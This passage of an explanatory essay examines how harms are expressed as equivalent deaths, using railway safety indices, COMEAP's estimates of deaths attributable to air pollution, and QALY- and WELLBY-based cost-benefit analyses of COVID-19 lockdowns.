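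An FWI total can be above zero even when nobody has died. RSSB attributed 1.7 FWI to assaults on railway workers in 2010/11, when no worker died in an assault. A total of 10 could mean ten deaths, 80 workers with broken bones or 10,000 passengers with bruises. The index gives the broken bones and the bruises the same number, but someone who accepts limited aggregation could agree that enough broken bones matter as much as ten deaths and would deny that the bruises do.

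Small weights can also make a serious management problem look negligible. A 2011 review found that Network Rail, which runs the tracks, and its contractors might have failed to report 500 to 600 injuries over five years. RSSB estimated the effect at about 0.5 FWI a year, equivalent to half a death. That hardly changes the index, but hundreds of missing reports suggest that many workers did not feel able to say they were hurt.

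## Deaths attributed to air pollution

Air pollution shortens lives, so analysts can report its harm in deaths without first weighing an injury or illness against dying. The figure of 29,000 UK deaths a year that appears in headlines comes from a formula, although it looks like a count, similar to the 40 accidental deaths in the railway figures. The committee that calculated it prefers to speak of "an effect equivalent to" that many deaths.

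### From a relative risk to a number of deaths

The main pollutant in these estimates is PM2.5, airborne particles less than 2.5 thousandths of a millimetre across. Breathing them for years raises the risk of dying from heart disease, lung disease and lung cancer. Death certificates rarely mention pollution, so epidemiologists compare death rates in places with cleaner and dirtier air. *Does air pollution kill 40,000 people each year in the UK?*, from the Winton Centre, a Cambridge group that studies how to communicate risk, traces the British figure to an American study from 2002. That study followed about 500,000 adults for some 15 years. After adjusting for age, smoking, education and other differences, the researchers estimated that the death rate rose by 6% for every extra 10 micrograms of PM2.5 per cubic metre of air.

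That gives a relative risk $R$ of 1.06, meaning the death rate with the extra pollution divided by the death rate without it. The number of attributable deaths is then

$$\text{attributable deaths} = \frac{R - 1}{R} \times \text{all deaths}$$

Suppose that 1,060 people die in a year in a town with 10 extra micrograms of PM2.5. Without the extra pollution, 1,000 would have died, so 60 deaths are attributable to it. The formula gives the same answer, because 0.06/1.06 is 5.66% and 5.66% of 1,060 is 60. It divides by $R$ because the 1,060 deaths already include the effect of the pollution.

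COMEAP's *The Mortality Effects of Long-Term Exposure to Particulate Air Pollution* (2010), by a committee that advises the British government, applied this method to deaths in 2008. People in England and Wales were exposed to an average of 9.46 micrograms of human-made PM2.5 per cubic metre of air, which gives a relative risk of $1.06^{0.946}$, or 1.057, and an attributable fraction of 5.36%. In those two countries, 499,701 people aged 30 and over died that year, so 26,799 deaths were attributable to the pollution. Another 1,560 in Scotland and 502 in Northern Ireland brought the UK total to 28,861.

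The total depends heavily on the relative risk. Experts consulted by COMEAP thought there was a 75% chance that the true increase in risk per 10 micrograms was between 1% and 12%. That range gives about 4,700 to 51,000 deaths for England and Wales. Over 60% of the UK total comes from concentrations below 7 micrograms, where the American study had no data. Counting only the effect of pollution above that level reduces the UK figure to 11,372.

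Other methods widen the range of estimates. The Winton Centre notes that the World Health Organization estimated only 16,000 deaths for the UK. *Burden of Disease Due to Ambient Particulate Matter in Germany* compared several methods, attributing 15,652 deaths to particulate matter in its main analysis and 42,469 with another method.

### Delayed deaths and lost years

Even if the relative risk were known perfectly, the result would be easy to misread. COMEAP points out that "no lives are ever saved" by cleaner air, because everyone dies eventually and cleaner air only delays their deaths. Removing an inflamed appendix also only delays death, but a surgeon knows whose death the operation delayed and can roughly estimate by how long. Nobody knows either of these things about cleaner air.

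Cleaner air would delay deaths, so it would not mean 29,000 fewer deaths every year. Rabl, in *Analysis of air pollution mortality in terms of life expectancy changes* (2006), explains this using a population with a constant birth rate. When the air becomes cleaner, fewer people die at first. Then the people who gained extra time begin to die, and annual deaths return to their old level, which must equal the number of births. The lasting gain is that people live longer, which makes the population larger and older.

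For this reason COMEAP advises against using annual deaths to judge a policy. It estimated that removing all human-made PM2.5 would add about 36.5 million years of life in the UK over 106 years, and about six months to the average life expectancy of a newborn. A more realistic cut of 1 microgram per cubic metre would add about 4 million years, or 20 days per newborn.

Years of life lost can also describe the harm in a single year. COMEAP calculated them from the attributable deaths, using the life expectancy people would have had without the pollution. The total for 2008 was 340,000 years, or just under 12 years for each attributable death. COMEAP applied the same percentage increase in risk to everyone over 30, so 12 years is the average life expectancy remaining to people over 30 when they die, whatever the cause. Halving the pollution would roughly halve both the deaths and the lost years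 and leave the average at 12, so the average doesn't measure how much life pollution takes from each of its victims.

The 340,000 years could be spread over the population in many ways, as COMEAP shows.

| Who lost time | Number of people | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Only the "attributable" deaths | 29,000 | 12 years |
| A tenth of those who died | 58,000 | 6 years |
| Everyone who died of cardiovascular disease | 191,000 | 2 years |
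| Everyone over 30 who died | 569,000 | 7 months |
| Everyone over 30, alive or dead | 38,348,000 | 3 days |

COMEAP considered the first row extremely unlikely. Much of the effect is on cardiovascular deaths, and heart disease usually has several causes, so pollution is more likely to hasten a death to which smoking, diet and age also contribute than to cause one by itself. COMEAP thought it more reasonable that pollution had contributed to the earlier deaths of up to 200,000 people, who lost about two years each on average, though it called this speculative. The Ecologist magazine ran the story under the headline *Air pollution linked to 200,000 premature deaths in UK*, so the same report became a source for two death tolls that differ by a factor of seven.

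In a 2012 statement quoted in Full Fact's *The 29,000 air pollution deaths that aren't quite what they seem*, COMEAP said that the number of attributable deaths was "an estimate of the total mortality effect in the local population", not the number of people whose lives pollution had shortened.

The 29,000 attributable deaths are closer to equivalent deaths than to a count of individual deaths. Dividing 340,000 lost years by the about 12 years lost in a typical death gives about 29,000. Dividing by the 50 years lost when a 30-year-old dies gives 6,800. In its full wording, "an effect equivalent to a specific number of deaths at typical ages", COMEAP at least specifies which kind of death it means.

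How the lost years are spread also matters to anyone who accepts limited aggregation. If 29,000 people each lose 12 years, the harm plainly belongs in the same class as other deaths, but someone might call each loss trivial if 38 million people each lose three days. The two cases are equally bad under full aggregation.

### Why nobody can count the victims

Better statistics on deaths would not settle which row of the table is right. Rabl illustrates this with a single smoggy day. Data from 90 American cities suggest that deaths rise by about 0.21% on a day with 10 extra micrograms of PM10, which includes slightly larger particles. In a region where 1,000 people normally die each day, that is about two extra deaths. Those two people might otherwise have lived for years, but the figures would be the same if the smog had brought everyone's death forward by three minutes, because two people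 who would have died just after midnight would then have died just before it.

Rabl argues that researchers can estimate the average loss of life expectancy from such a rise, but not the total number of deaths the smog brought forward. The two extra deaths are only a lower limit on that total. Rabl estimates the average loss at about three minutes per person, using a model that starts by assuming everyone loses the same amount of time. This estimate covers only the immediate loss from one day's smog. Measuring the effect of breathing polluted air for decades requires studies that follow people for years, like the American one behind the British estimate.

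Part of the confusion comes from the word "attributable". The epidemiologists Greenland and Robins distinguish an excess case, which would not have occurred by the end of the study without the exposure, from an etiologic case, to which the exposure contributed. Every excess case is etiologic, but some etiologic cases are not excess cases. If pollution moves a woman's fatal heart attack from 2030 to 2028, her death is an excess death in a study that ends in 2029 but not in one that ends in 2040, because she would have died by then anyway. It is an etiologic death in both. Over a long enough period, pollution causes no excess deaths, even if it shortens many lives.

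"Premature death" usually means an etiologic death, one that came earlier because of the exposure. COMEAP avoids the term. If pollution slightly hastens every death, everyone dies prematurely, and the term no longer distinguishes a group of victims.

*Premature Deaths, Statistical Lives, and Years of Life Lost* (Hammitt, Morfeld and colleagues, 2020) shows that mortality data can't reveal the number of etiologic deaths, even if they come from a randomised trial. In an invented example, two towns each have 1,000 residents aged 80. In clean air, 100 of these people in each town would die every year for the next ten years. Both towns are polluted, and their death records are identical.

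| Year | Deaths in clean air | Deaths in each polluted town | Early deaths in Ashby | Early deaths in Burton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 to 9, each year | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |

In Ashby, pollution kills 100 people in the first year who would otherwise have lived until the tenth, so each loses nine years. It has no effect on anyone else. In Burton, everyone who would have survived the first year dies one year early, so 900 victims lose a year each. Both towns lose 900 years of life. A researcher with complete records from both towns, and from a third town with clean air, could work out the 900 years but couldn't tell Ashby from Burton.

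The usual formula gives the wrong number of deaths for both polluted towns. At the start of the fifth year, each has 500 of these residents left, compared with 600 in the clean town. In all three towns, 100 of them die that year, so the death rate is 20% with pollution and 16.7% without it. The relative risk is 1.2, and the formula attributes 17 of the 100 deaths in each polluted town to pollution. The true number is 0 in Ashby and 100 in Burton.

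The data set limits on the number of victims, although they can't identify it exactly. From the end of the first year to the end of the ninth, the polluted towns have 100 fewer survivors than the clean one. Those 100 missing people must have died early, so there are at least 100 victims. In general, the minimum number of victims is the largest difference at any time between the number of people alive without pollution and the number alive with it.

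Now suppose pollution multiplies the death rate by the same $R$ at every age. When a share $s$ of people would still be alive in clean air, only $s^R$ are alive in polluted air. If $R$ is just above 1, the gap is

$$s - s^R \approx (R - 1) \times s \ln(1/s)$$

This gap is widest when $s = 1/e$, or about 0.37, where it equals 0.37 × ($R$ − 1). When $R$ is close to 1, the attributable fraction, $(R-1)/R$, is almost the same as $R - 1$. The number of early deaths is therefore at least about 37% of the attributable deaths, which is the lower limit that Hammitt and colleagues report. Their upper limit is every death among exposed people, because pollution might bring each death forward a little. Both limits assume that pollution causes the higher death rate, and if it doesn't, the number of early deaths could be zero.

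For the UK in 2008, the limits on the number of victims are about 10,600 and 569,000. At the lower limit, each victim would have lost 32 years of life on average, which is hard to believe because the pollutant mostly worsens diseases of old age. Still, the number could mathematically be lower than the 29,000 that COMEAP had treated as the low extreme.

Hammitt and colleagues add that the total number of lost years can't be broken down by age or cause of death. In Ashby, all the lost years belonged to the residents who would have lived longest, but the records would not show it. A claim that most of the years lost to pollution belong to the very old, or to heart patients, therefore needs evidence about how pollution damages the body, in addition to data on death rates.

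### What the death count is good for

Many researchers who calculate attributable deaths accept most of this. Peter Morfeld and Thomas Erren, two of Hammitt's co-authors, had earlier criticised a World Health Organization project for misinterpreting the formula. In their second reply, *Response to: Premature deaths attributed to ambient air pollutants*, Héroux, Anderson and colleagues (2017) agreed that the formula can overestimate or underestimate deaths. They said they had never meant the figure to refer to identifiable people, and defended it as a reasonable though ambiguous estimate. They preferred years of life lost, and noted that the Global Burden of Disease study has always reported both deaths and lost years of healthy life.

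The death count works best for comparing risks. According to the Winton Centre, about 22,000 deaths a year in England are attributable to alcohol and about 80,000 to smoking. UKHSA's *Understanding the impact of particulate air pollution* (2015) described the toll of PM2.5 as "an effect equivalent to" about 25,000 deaths, using COMEAP's wording. All three figures are statistical estimates, so they share many of the same faults, and comparing them shows roughly how large a problem pollution is. Few people would learn as much from hearing that the country loses 340,000 years of life to pollution, since hardly anyone knows whether that is a lot.

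Simply comparing the number of deaths from air pollution and road accidents exaggerates the gap between their tolls. Full Fact recommends the 29,000 figure for this comparison, but that figure is a statistical estimate, whereas road deaths are of identifiable people, many of them young. If 1,000 road victims lose 40 years each, the total equals the years lost in about 3,400 deaths attributed to pollution. COMEAP found that particle pollution took a greater toll than road accidents even when measured in years of life.

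Deaths attributed to different risk factors also can't be added together. Our World in Data's *Why isn't it possible to sum up the deaths* explains that one death can depend on several risk factors. If either not smoking or breathing cleaner air would have kept a man alive that year, his death counts under both smoking and air pollution.

A widely repeated British figure of 40,000 deaths combines estimates for two pollutants. The Royal College of Physicians started with 29,000 deaths attributed to particles and 23,500 attributed to nitrogen dioxide, a gas that comes largely from diesel engines. These add up to 52,500, but the two pollutants tend to occur together, so studies of each partly measure the effect of the other. The college settled on 40,000, which the Winton Centre suspects it chose as a round number about halfway between 29,000 and 52,500.

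Some of COMEAP's members would prefer not to use death counts when talking to the public. Brunekreef, Miller and Hurley (2007), in *The brave new world of lives sacrificed and saved*, argue that a pollutant that contributes to chronic disease probably contributes to the deaths of everyone exposed, more in some people than in others. They recommend reporting the average loss of life expectancy, and suggest that telling people their "real age", as lifestyle websites do, might communicate the risk better than a number of deaths. This is more accurate about who is affected, but an average of "six months" sounds like a small loss for everybody, when some people may lose ten years and others nothing.

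### Recent changes in Britain and the United States

In 2022, COMEAP's *Statement on quantifying mortality associated with long-term exposure to PM2.5* raised the recommended relative risk from 1.06 to 1.08 per 10 micrograms per cubic metre, based on a review of studies from around the world. This change alone raises the estimate of attributable deaths in 2008 from 29,000 to about 38,000. COMEAP also warned that the new value includes some of the effect of other pollutants. In five studies, adjusting for nitrogen dioxide lowered the relative risk for particles from 1.07 to 1.02.

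COMEAP reviewed the formula again in *Shape of the concentration-response curve linking PM2.5 with all-cause mortality* (2025). Some recent studies had suggested that each microgram does more harm when the air is already fairly clean, which would raise the estimates for Britain. Other studies contradicted this, so COMEAP kept its assumption that every microgram adds about the same risk. It gave England's average PM2.5 in 2022, including natural particles, as 7.8 micrograms. At a relative risk of 1.08, this makes 5.8% of adult deaths attributable to PM2.5, compared with 5.4% in the original estimate for England and Wales in 2008. The air had become cleaner since 2008, so the higher percentage does not mean that pollution had increased.

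American regulators used to value these deaths in dollars but no longer do. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) multiplied the number of deaths a rule would prevent by the value of a statistical life, and adjusted the result for delay. *Spatiotemporally Detailed Quantification of Air Quality Benefits of Emissions Reductions* describes the recommended method, which assumes that 30% of the benefit arrives in the first year, 50% over the next four and the rest by year 20. Discounting at 3% a year then lowers the value of the benefit by about 9%. Newsday reports that, under President Biden, the EPA estimated that a stricter PM2.5 limit would prevent up to 4,500 premature deaths by 2032 and that each dollar spent could bring as much as $77 in health benefits.

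On 12 January 2026, in its analysis of a rule on gas turbines, the EPA announced that it would no longer put a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing PM2.5 and ozone. According to Harvard EELP's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026), the agency said its earlier practice had often given the public "false precision and confidence". Health Policy Watch's *Monetary Cost of Air Pollution's Health Impacts Dropped From EPA Assessments* notes that the analysis still estimated the cost to industry, at about $22.6 million a year. The EPA said it would keep estimating emissions and would return to dollar values once it had enough confidence in the modelling.

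In a 2026 rebuttal, *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, economists at Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, argue that regulatory analysis has always involved uncertainty and that the EPA has abandoned its own guidelines. The EPA has a point about precision, since estimates of attributable deaths can be wrong by a factor of two or more. But it specifically complained that earlier analyses gave single figures without ranges, and it could have fixed that by publishing ranges, as COMEAP does. If an analysis lists costs in dollars but leaves the health benefits blank, readers may treat the benefits as zero.

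Although nobody can count the deaths that air pollution hastened, Hammitt and colleagues show that economists can still put a dollar value on a reduction in risk. The value depends on what people would pay for a smaller risk, so the distribution of benefits doesn't affect it if nobody can tell who benefits more than others. The distribution could affect the value if some people, such as those with weak hearts, knew that they had more to gain. Another option is to value the extra life expectancy directly, which Nielsen, Chilton and McDonald (2026), in *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions and Health Improvements*, propose as a common basis for pricing statistical lives, years of life and QALYs. Regulators could then put a price on cleaner air without reporting any number of deaths.

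## Pandemic restrictions and other social harms expressed as deaths

Air pollution kills people, even if nobody can count them, whereas a lockdown mostly deprives people of income, schooling and company. In 2020 economists measured these losses on the same scale as the COVID-19 deaths that lockdowns prevented, and reached very different conclusions. One group wanted Britain to ease its restrictions substantially, another thought the best time to end them was mid-June, and one economist concluded that no country should have introduced any. They disagreed about the virus and about how much income or happiness equals a year of life.

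An analyst can divide lost income by a price per QALY, or compare lost life satisfaction with the satisfaction in a year of life. In both methods, "deaths" are only a unit for expressing an equivalent harm. An analyst can also forecast how many people will actually die because a country has become poorer.

### Dividing lost income by a price per QALY

Miles, Stedman and Heald (2020), in *Living with COVID-19*, judged the British lockdown by the standards the NHS applies to medicines. A short account of their research on VoxEU, *UK lockdown balancing costs against benefits*, uses a set of assumptions that favours a three-month lockdown. It subtracts the 60,000 excess deaths that had occurred from the 500,000 deaths that Imperial College London forecast if nobody changed their behaviour. The last two rows of the table extend the calculation to equivalent deaths.

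| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Lives saved (500,000 − 60,000) | 440,000 |
| QALYs saved, at 10 per life | 4.4 million |
| Value at £30,000 per QALY | £132 billion |
| National income lost in 2020 (13–14% of £2.2 trillion) | about £300 billion |
| Two-thirds of that, blamed on the lockdown | about £200 billion |
| QALYs equal to £200 billion, at £30,000 each | 6.7 million |
| Deaths equal to £200 billion, at 10 QALYs each | 667,000 |

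At this price, the lockdown would not have been worth its cost even if it had prevented all 500,000 deaths. Above about £45,000 per QALY, it would have been, and at £60,000 its cost is equivalent to only 333,000 deaths. Miles and his co-authors also tried three times the NHS price and still thought the costs probably exceeded the benefits. At a cost of £200 billion, that is true only if the lockdown saved fewer than about 222,000 lives.

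They considered it "wildly unlikely" that people would have carried on as normal without a lockdown, and they may well be right. But if people would have stayed at home anyway, restaurants would have lost customers even without a lockdown, so the lockdown caused less of the lost income. Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, objected that the calculation also left out the value of future treatments (Kent (2020), in *Counting the costs of COVID-19*).

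Miles and his co-authors value a QALY at £30,000, then the top of the NHS's usual range, so that the government treats COVID-19 like cancer or dementia. This consistency is fair when the money would otherwise go to other patients. But most of the £200 billion would have gone on rent, meals, holidays and taxes, so dividing it by £30,000 gives the health it could have bought at NHS prices, not the health the country lost.

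### Counting lost life satisfaction

A wellbeing year, or WELLBY, is one point of life satisfaction on a 0-to-10 scale for one person for one year. Someone whose satisfaction falls from 7 to 5 for six months loses one WELLBY. The unit covers loneliness and unemployment as well as illness.

Layard, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *When to Release the Lockdown*, used the WELLBY to compare ending the British lockdown on a given date with ending it a month later. Average life satisfaction in the UK was about 7.5, so they counted each lost year of life as 7.5 WELLBYs. They assumed that people who died of COVID-19 would otherwise have lived another six years, so each death was a loss of 45 WELLBYs. The table shows their figures for 1 May, and its final column divides each figure by 45.

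| Effect of ending on 1 May instead of 1 June | Main assumption | WELLBYs | Equivalent deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| More income | Gain of 3.7% of a year's income, at 0.002 points per 1% | +480,000 | 10,700 |
| Less unemployment | A year without work costs the worker 0.7 and other people 2.1 | +790,000 | 17,600 |
| Better mental health | Lockdown makes existing illness a tenth worse for 13 million people | +200,000 | 4,400 |
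| More confidence in government | Confidence would fall 4 points in May | +90,000 | 2,000 |
| More schooling | Half the benefit of school continues at home | +50,000 | 1,100 |
| More COVID-19 deaths | 35,000 deaths, six years lost in each | −1,580,000 | 35,000 |
| More traffic and pollution | Road deaths, commuting, emissions and dirty air return | −300,000 | 6,700 |
| Total | | −270,000 | 6,000 |

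On these figures, Britain should not have reopened on 1 May. The economic damage grew each month, and the net benefit of reopening became slightly positive for 1 June, so Layard and colleagues put the best date at around mid-June. They called the numbers purely illustrative. One number seems to be a slip, because the text gives the value of a month's lower carbon emissions as 7,000 WELLBYs and the table gives it as 70,000. Correcting it would still leave the net benefit negative for 1 May and positive for 1 June.

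The income row accounts for most of the disagreement with Miles and his co-authors. A gain of 3.7% of national income is about £81 billion. At the NHS price of £30,000 per QALY, and six QALYs per death, that equals 452,000 deaths. In the WELLBY table, the same gain for the same month equals 10,700 deaths, which is lower by a factor of 42. If Layard and colleagues had used the NHS price, they would have wanted to end the lockdown at once.

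Layard and colleagues' income row is small because surveys find that extra income raises life satisfaction only a little. For someone earning £20,000, they calculate that a year of life is worth £750,000. They also argue that the NHS price must be too low, because the public supported a lockdown that that price could never justify. VoxEU replies that if a year of life were worth close to £750,000, health spending should be vastly higher, and people would surely spend more than 1.5% of national income on private care. Layard and colleagues say the NHS needn't pay £750,000 because other public services can also raise wellbeing cheaply. That may explain the NHS budget, but it doesn't explain why people spend so little of their own money on care.

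HM Treasury's *Wellbeing discussion paper* (2021) later recommended a rate between the two, £13,000 per WELLBY, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000. At £13,000, the £81 billion comes to 6.3 million WELLBYs instead of 480,000, and ending the lockdown on 1 May is easily the better choice.

The table also largely leaves out freedom. It has no row for people who were in good mental health and kept their jobs but couldn't see their friends for a month. If everyone in the UK lost a twentieth of a point of life satisfaction in May for that reason, the loss would be about 270,000 WELLBYs, enough to cancel the whole deficit. Layard and colleagues acknowledge that many aspects are missing, but even a small omission like this one can reverse the table's conclusion.

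### Where dead belongs on the satisfaction scale

Counting a year of life as 7.5 WELLBYs assumes that being dead is as bad as a life satisfaction of 0. To estimate what level is equivalent to death, researchers ask people at what life satisfaction they would be indifferent between living on and not living at all. Frijters and Krekel (2022) put this level at around 2, and report that the UK Treasury uses 1. A year in good health is then worth 6 or 7 WELLBYs, which implies that healthy people score about 8.

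To convert WELLBYs into QALYs, an analyst divides by the number of WELLBYs in one QALY, which depends on where being dead is placed on the life satisfaction scale. If dead is scored at 1, a QALY is worth 7 WELLBYs, and a loss of 42,000 WELLBYs equals 6,000 QALYs. If dead is scored at 2, a QALY is worth 6 WELLBYs, and the same loss equals 7,000 QALYs. At 50 QALYs lost per death, these losses are equivalent to 120 and 140 deaths.

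This modest-looking difference is enough to change the advice about the lockdown. The table below shows the 1 May decision recalculated with only the value of the COVID-19 deaths changed.

| Life satisfaction equal to being dead | WELLBYs lost per death | Lockdown's harms in May, in equivalent deaths | Total for ending on 1 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 35,800 | −270,000 |
| 1 | 39 | 41,300 | −60,000 |
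| 2 | 33 | 48,800 | +150,000 |

If being dead is scored as 2, Britain should have reopened on 1 May. Converting the road deaths and mental illness at the new rate as well lowers the last total to about +110,000, which is still positive. Layard and colleagues knew of the evidence for 2 but explained in a footnote that they did not use it because they wanted "to give adequate weight to the cost of death". That is a defensible moral choice, but the verdict on 1 May depends on it.

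A higher zero point also brings back the problem of states worse than dead. If being dead is scored as 2, someone who expects to live ten more years at a life satisfaction of 1.5 has −5 WELLBYs ahead, so their death counts as a gain.

In *How (Not) to Make Trade-Offs Between Health and Other Goods* (2021), Kauppinen, a philosopher at the University of Helsinki, reports a calculation by Paul Frijters, an economist at the London School of Economics. Frijters estimated in April 2020 that unemployment caused by lockdowns would reduce global wellbeing by at least 50 million WELLBYs, which he equated with 1.7 million deaths of people with five good years left. This is about 30 WELLBYs per death, or 6 per year, which fits a zero point of about 2. If the zero point is 0 and each year counts as 7.5 WELLBYs, the same unemployment equals 1.3 million deaths. After adding other losses of wellbeing, Frijters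 concluded that restrictions would have been a mistake even if they had prevented 200 million deaths of people with three years left.

### Deaths forecast from lost income

Lost income can also kill people. Miles (2021), in *Covid-19*, argues that locking down was not simply a choice between lives and money. People missed scans and treatment during lockdowns, unemployment and loneliness damaged their mental health, and a poorer country has less to spend on health care later.

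To forecast the deaths, a researcher estimates how much death rates rise when income falls, then applies that estimate to the expected fall. Suppose 600,000 people normally die in a country each year, and each 1% fall in income raises the death rate by 0.1%. If income falls by 10%, the death rate rises by 1% and 6,000 more people die. These deaths are statistical, like those attributed to air pollution, but the forecast can be tested. If the recession comes and death rates don't rise, the forecast was wrong. Death records can't confirm or refute an equivalence, such as the claim that £200 billion equals 667,000 deaths.

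Such forecasts are hard to make because the pandemic and the restrictions came at the same time. In the week ending 10 April 2020, Britain had about 2,300 more deaths from causes other than COVID-19 than in previous years. Layard and colleagues left these deaths out because they couldn't tell whether people had avoided hospitals because of the lockdown or because they feared infection. If fear was the reason, reopening could have kept more people away. Restrictions also prevented some deaths from causes other than the virus. Layard and colleagues assumed a 73% fall in road deaths, or about 145 fewer deaths a month by their figures.

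With the money method, adding the forecast deaths to the equivalent deaths risks counting the same harm twice. Dividing £200 billion by £30,000 treats the whole sum as lost health, so it in effect already includes the people who die because they or their hospitals are poorer. The WELLBY method has less of this problem, because it takes the link between income and satisfaction from surveys, which cover only people who are still alive.

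### What a correct total would leave out

Kauppinen argues that even if all the figures were right, and a month of lockdown did as much harm to wellbeing as 35,800 deaths, this wouldn't settle whether to end it. In his view, a government that sacrifices some people's interests to other people's must be able to justify the choice to those who lose out, provided they are reasonable. Two of his examples show why he thinks a price per QALY fails this test for restrictions, even if it is acceptable in a hospital.

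In the first case, a hospital can afford only one of two cancer treatments and picks the one that costs less per QALY. It can tell the patients whose treatment it didn't fund that the money bought more health for people who needed it just as much.

In the second example, closing restaurants in part of the UK costs £10 million a week and saves 30 old people, who would each have lived another five years in perfect health. The cost is about £67,000 per QALY, so by NHS standards the restaurants should stay open. But the government can't tell those 30 people that it is using the money to meet an equally urgent need. Some of the £10 million will pay for someone's dental care, and some may buy a restaurant owner another luxury car. Kauppinen holds a form of limited aggregation, so he thinks benefits this minor can't count against a life at all. On his view, 10,000 people becoming homeless could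 outweigh ten deaths, but 100,000 people losing their Christmas bonuses could not.

A total leaves out, among other things, how a loss is spread across people. In the WELLBY table, the income row adds up less than a hundredth of a point for each of 65 million people, while the COVID-19 row adds up six years lost by each of 35,000 people.

The total also doesn't distinguish between causing harm and failing to prevent it. Many people think a person has a stronger claim not to be harmed than to be rescued. This distinction matters, but people on both sides of the lockdown debate can appeal to it. Those who favour reopening can argue that a government that bans a waiter from working causes the loss of income, whereas the virus causes the deaths. Those who favour restrictions can reply that customers and waiters also spread the virus, and Kauppinen denies that anyone has a moral right to impose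 a risk of serious harm on innocent people.

A diner can consent to the risk of infection for herself but not for the neighbour she later infects, and a waiter who loses his job because of restrictions didn't consent to that either. People accept some small risks they never chose, such as those from traffic or a plane falling on them. But in Kauppinen's pandemic example, some people face an 8–10% chance of dying, which he compares to being forced to play Russian roulette.

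A government can make up for some losses, but it can't compensate the dead. The British government paid workers on leave 80% of their wages, up to £2,500 a month, and people who lose their jobs can find new ones. A WELLBY total reflects how long a loss lasts, so a month without work counts for less than a year without it. But the total doesn't show that the government could still reduce the 17,600 equivalent deaths from unemployment by spending more on helping people back into work, while the 35,000 deaths from COVID-19 would be irreversible. Lost schooling is harder to classify because some children catch up and others never do.

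### Whether every policy sets a rate of exchange

The standard reply is that a government can't avoid trading deaths against other harms. Layard and colleagues say that any choice between policies rests on "implicit guesses" about what each policy will do and how much each result matters. A minister who reopens schools in June has accepted some number of deaths in exchange for some education, whether or not anyone calculated either amount. Writing the numbers down at least lets other people challenge them.

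Kauppinen's alternative shows how much of this is true. He sorts people's claims into weak, moderate and strong, and balances the weakest against each other first. Whatever is left over then counts against the stronger claims, except that weak claims alone can't tip the balance against someone's life. He tries the method on an invented population of 100,000, with these harms on top of those in a normal year:

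| | No restrictions | Moderate restrictions | Strict restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths, at least five years lost in each | 3,000 | 600 | 300 |
| People made destitute | 500 | 1,500 | 3,000 |
| Permanent lung damage | 1,000 | – | – |
| Significant mental health problems | – | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| Children permanently behind at school | – | – | 500 |
| Temporary unemployment | 4,000 | 8,000 | 13,000 |
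| Mild illness | 25,000 | 8,000 | 3,000 |

Kauppinen chooses moderate restrictions because he judges that saving 2,400 lives is worth making 1,000 more people destitute and the additional mental illness and unemployment. But he would not impose strict restrictions to save another 300 lives, because they would make 1,500 more people destitute, cause 4,000 more mental health problems and leave 500 children behind. His own judgments therefore set exchange rates between deaths and other harms, or at least limits on those rates. He suggests that time trade-offs and standard gambles could help refine them, and that governments should publish the comparisons they use.

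So the reply is right that some exchange rate between serious harms is unavoidable, but it doesn't follow that every harm has one. A government that closes businesses to save ten lives, eliminating 100,000 Christmas bonuses, shows only that it values a life at more than 10,000 bonuses. It might make the same choice however many bonuses were at stake, in which case it has no exchange rate between bonuses and lives.

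### How many jobs people would give up to save a life

Filippin and Mantovani (2025), in *Moral preferences over health-wealth trade-offs*, asked people how many lost jobs they would accept to save a life. In December 2021 they recruited 2,490 adults online, a third each from Italy, the UK and the US, and kept 2,412 after removing those who failed an attention check or answered too fast. Each participant made 25 choices between two scenarios for their own country, one with fewer COVID-19 deaths and the other with fewer lost jobs. Saving one more life meant losing 0.25, 5, 10, 20 or 100 jobs, depending on the question.

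Participants chose the option with fewer deaths 67% of the time. The share was 92% when one job was lost for every four deaths avoided and 40% when 100 jobs were lost for each death avoided, so most people weighed the numbers rather than following a rule.

| | Italy | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that favoured fewer deaths | 60% | 68% | 73% |
| Participants who always chose fewer deaths | 15% | 34% | 31% |
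| Average number of jobs judged equal to one life | 10.7 | 14.6 | 19.0 |

The researchers calculated the last row by fitting a mathematical model to the choices. It covers only participants whose answers varied with the number of jobs lost per life saved. Including those who always favoured lives (or always favoured jobs) raises the estimated weight on deaths from 0.95 to 0.98. Where deaths and job losses are equal in number, this changes the rate from 19 jobs per life to about 49. As in the earlier surveys, the average depends heavily on how researchers handle answers from people who won't trade. Some of those people may have had a limit above 100 jobs, which the survey couldn't detect.

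Even participants who traded lives against jobs did not use a single rate. The more deaths a scenario already contained, the less they cared about one more, and the same was true of lost jobs. In the scenario with the most job losses and the fewest deaths, Americans valued a life at 37 jobs, nearly twice their average. The same levelling off of concern may explain this pattern and could explain some off-scale refusals. If so, participants' answers are a poor guide in a disaster.

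Older, more left-wing and more risk-averse participants gave more weight to deaths. Having caught the virus, or living somewhere with many deaths, made no clear difference. Italians gave the least weight to deaths although their government had imposed the strictest measures, and the researchers could not explain this by local unemployment. The samples were not representative, and people may favour saving lives more in a questionnaire than they would if their own jobs were at risk. The differences between countries are therefore less certain than the general pattern.

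The average rates look close to the one in the WELLBY analysis. In Layard and colleagues' figures, a death equals 45 WELLBYs and a year of unemployment equals 2.8, including its effect on other people, so one death equals about 16 years of unemployment. Frijters's estimate, as Kauppinen reports it, equates 1.7 million deaths with unemployment for 80 million people, or about 47 people per death. Kauppinen gives the figure as four people per death, which makes the trade look much harder to defend than it is. But the survey scenarios gave only the numbers of deaths and lost jobs, without the victims' ages or the length of unemployment. A participant who pictured a 40-year-old dying and a worker finding another job within a month would need a very different rate from one who pictured a 90-year-old dying and a factory town that never recovered.
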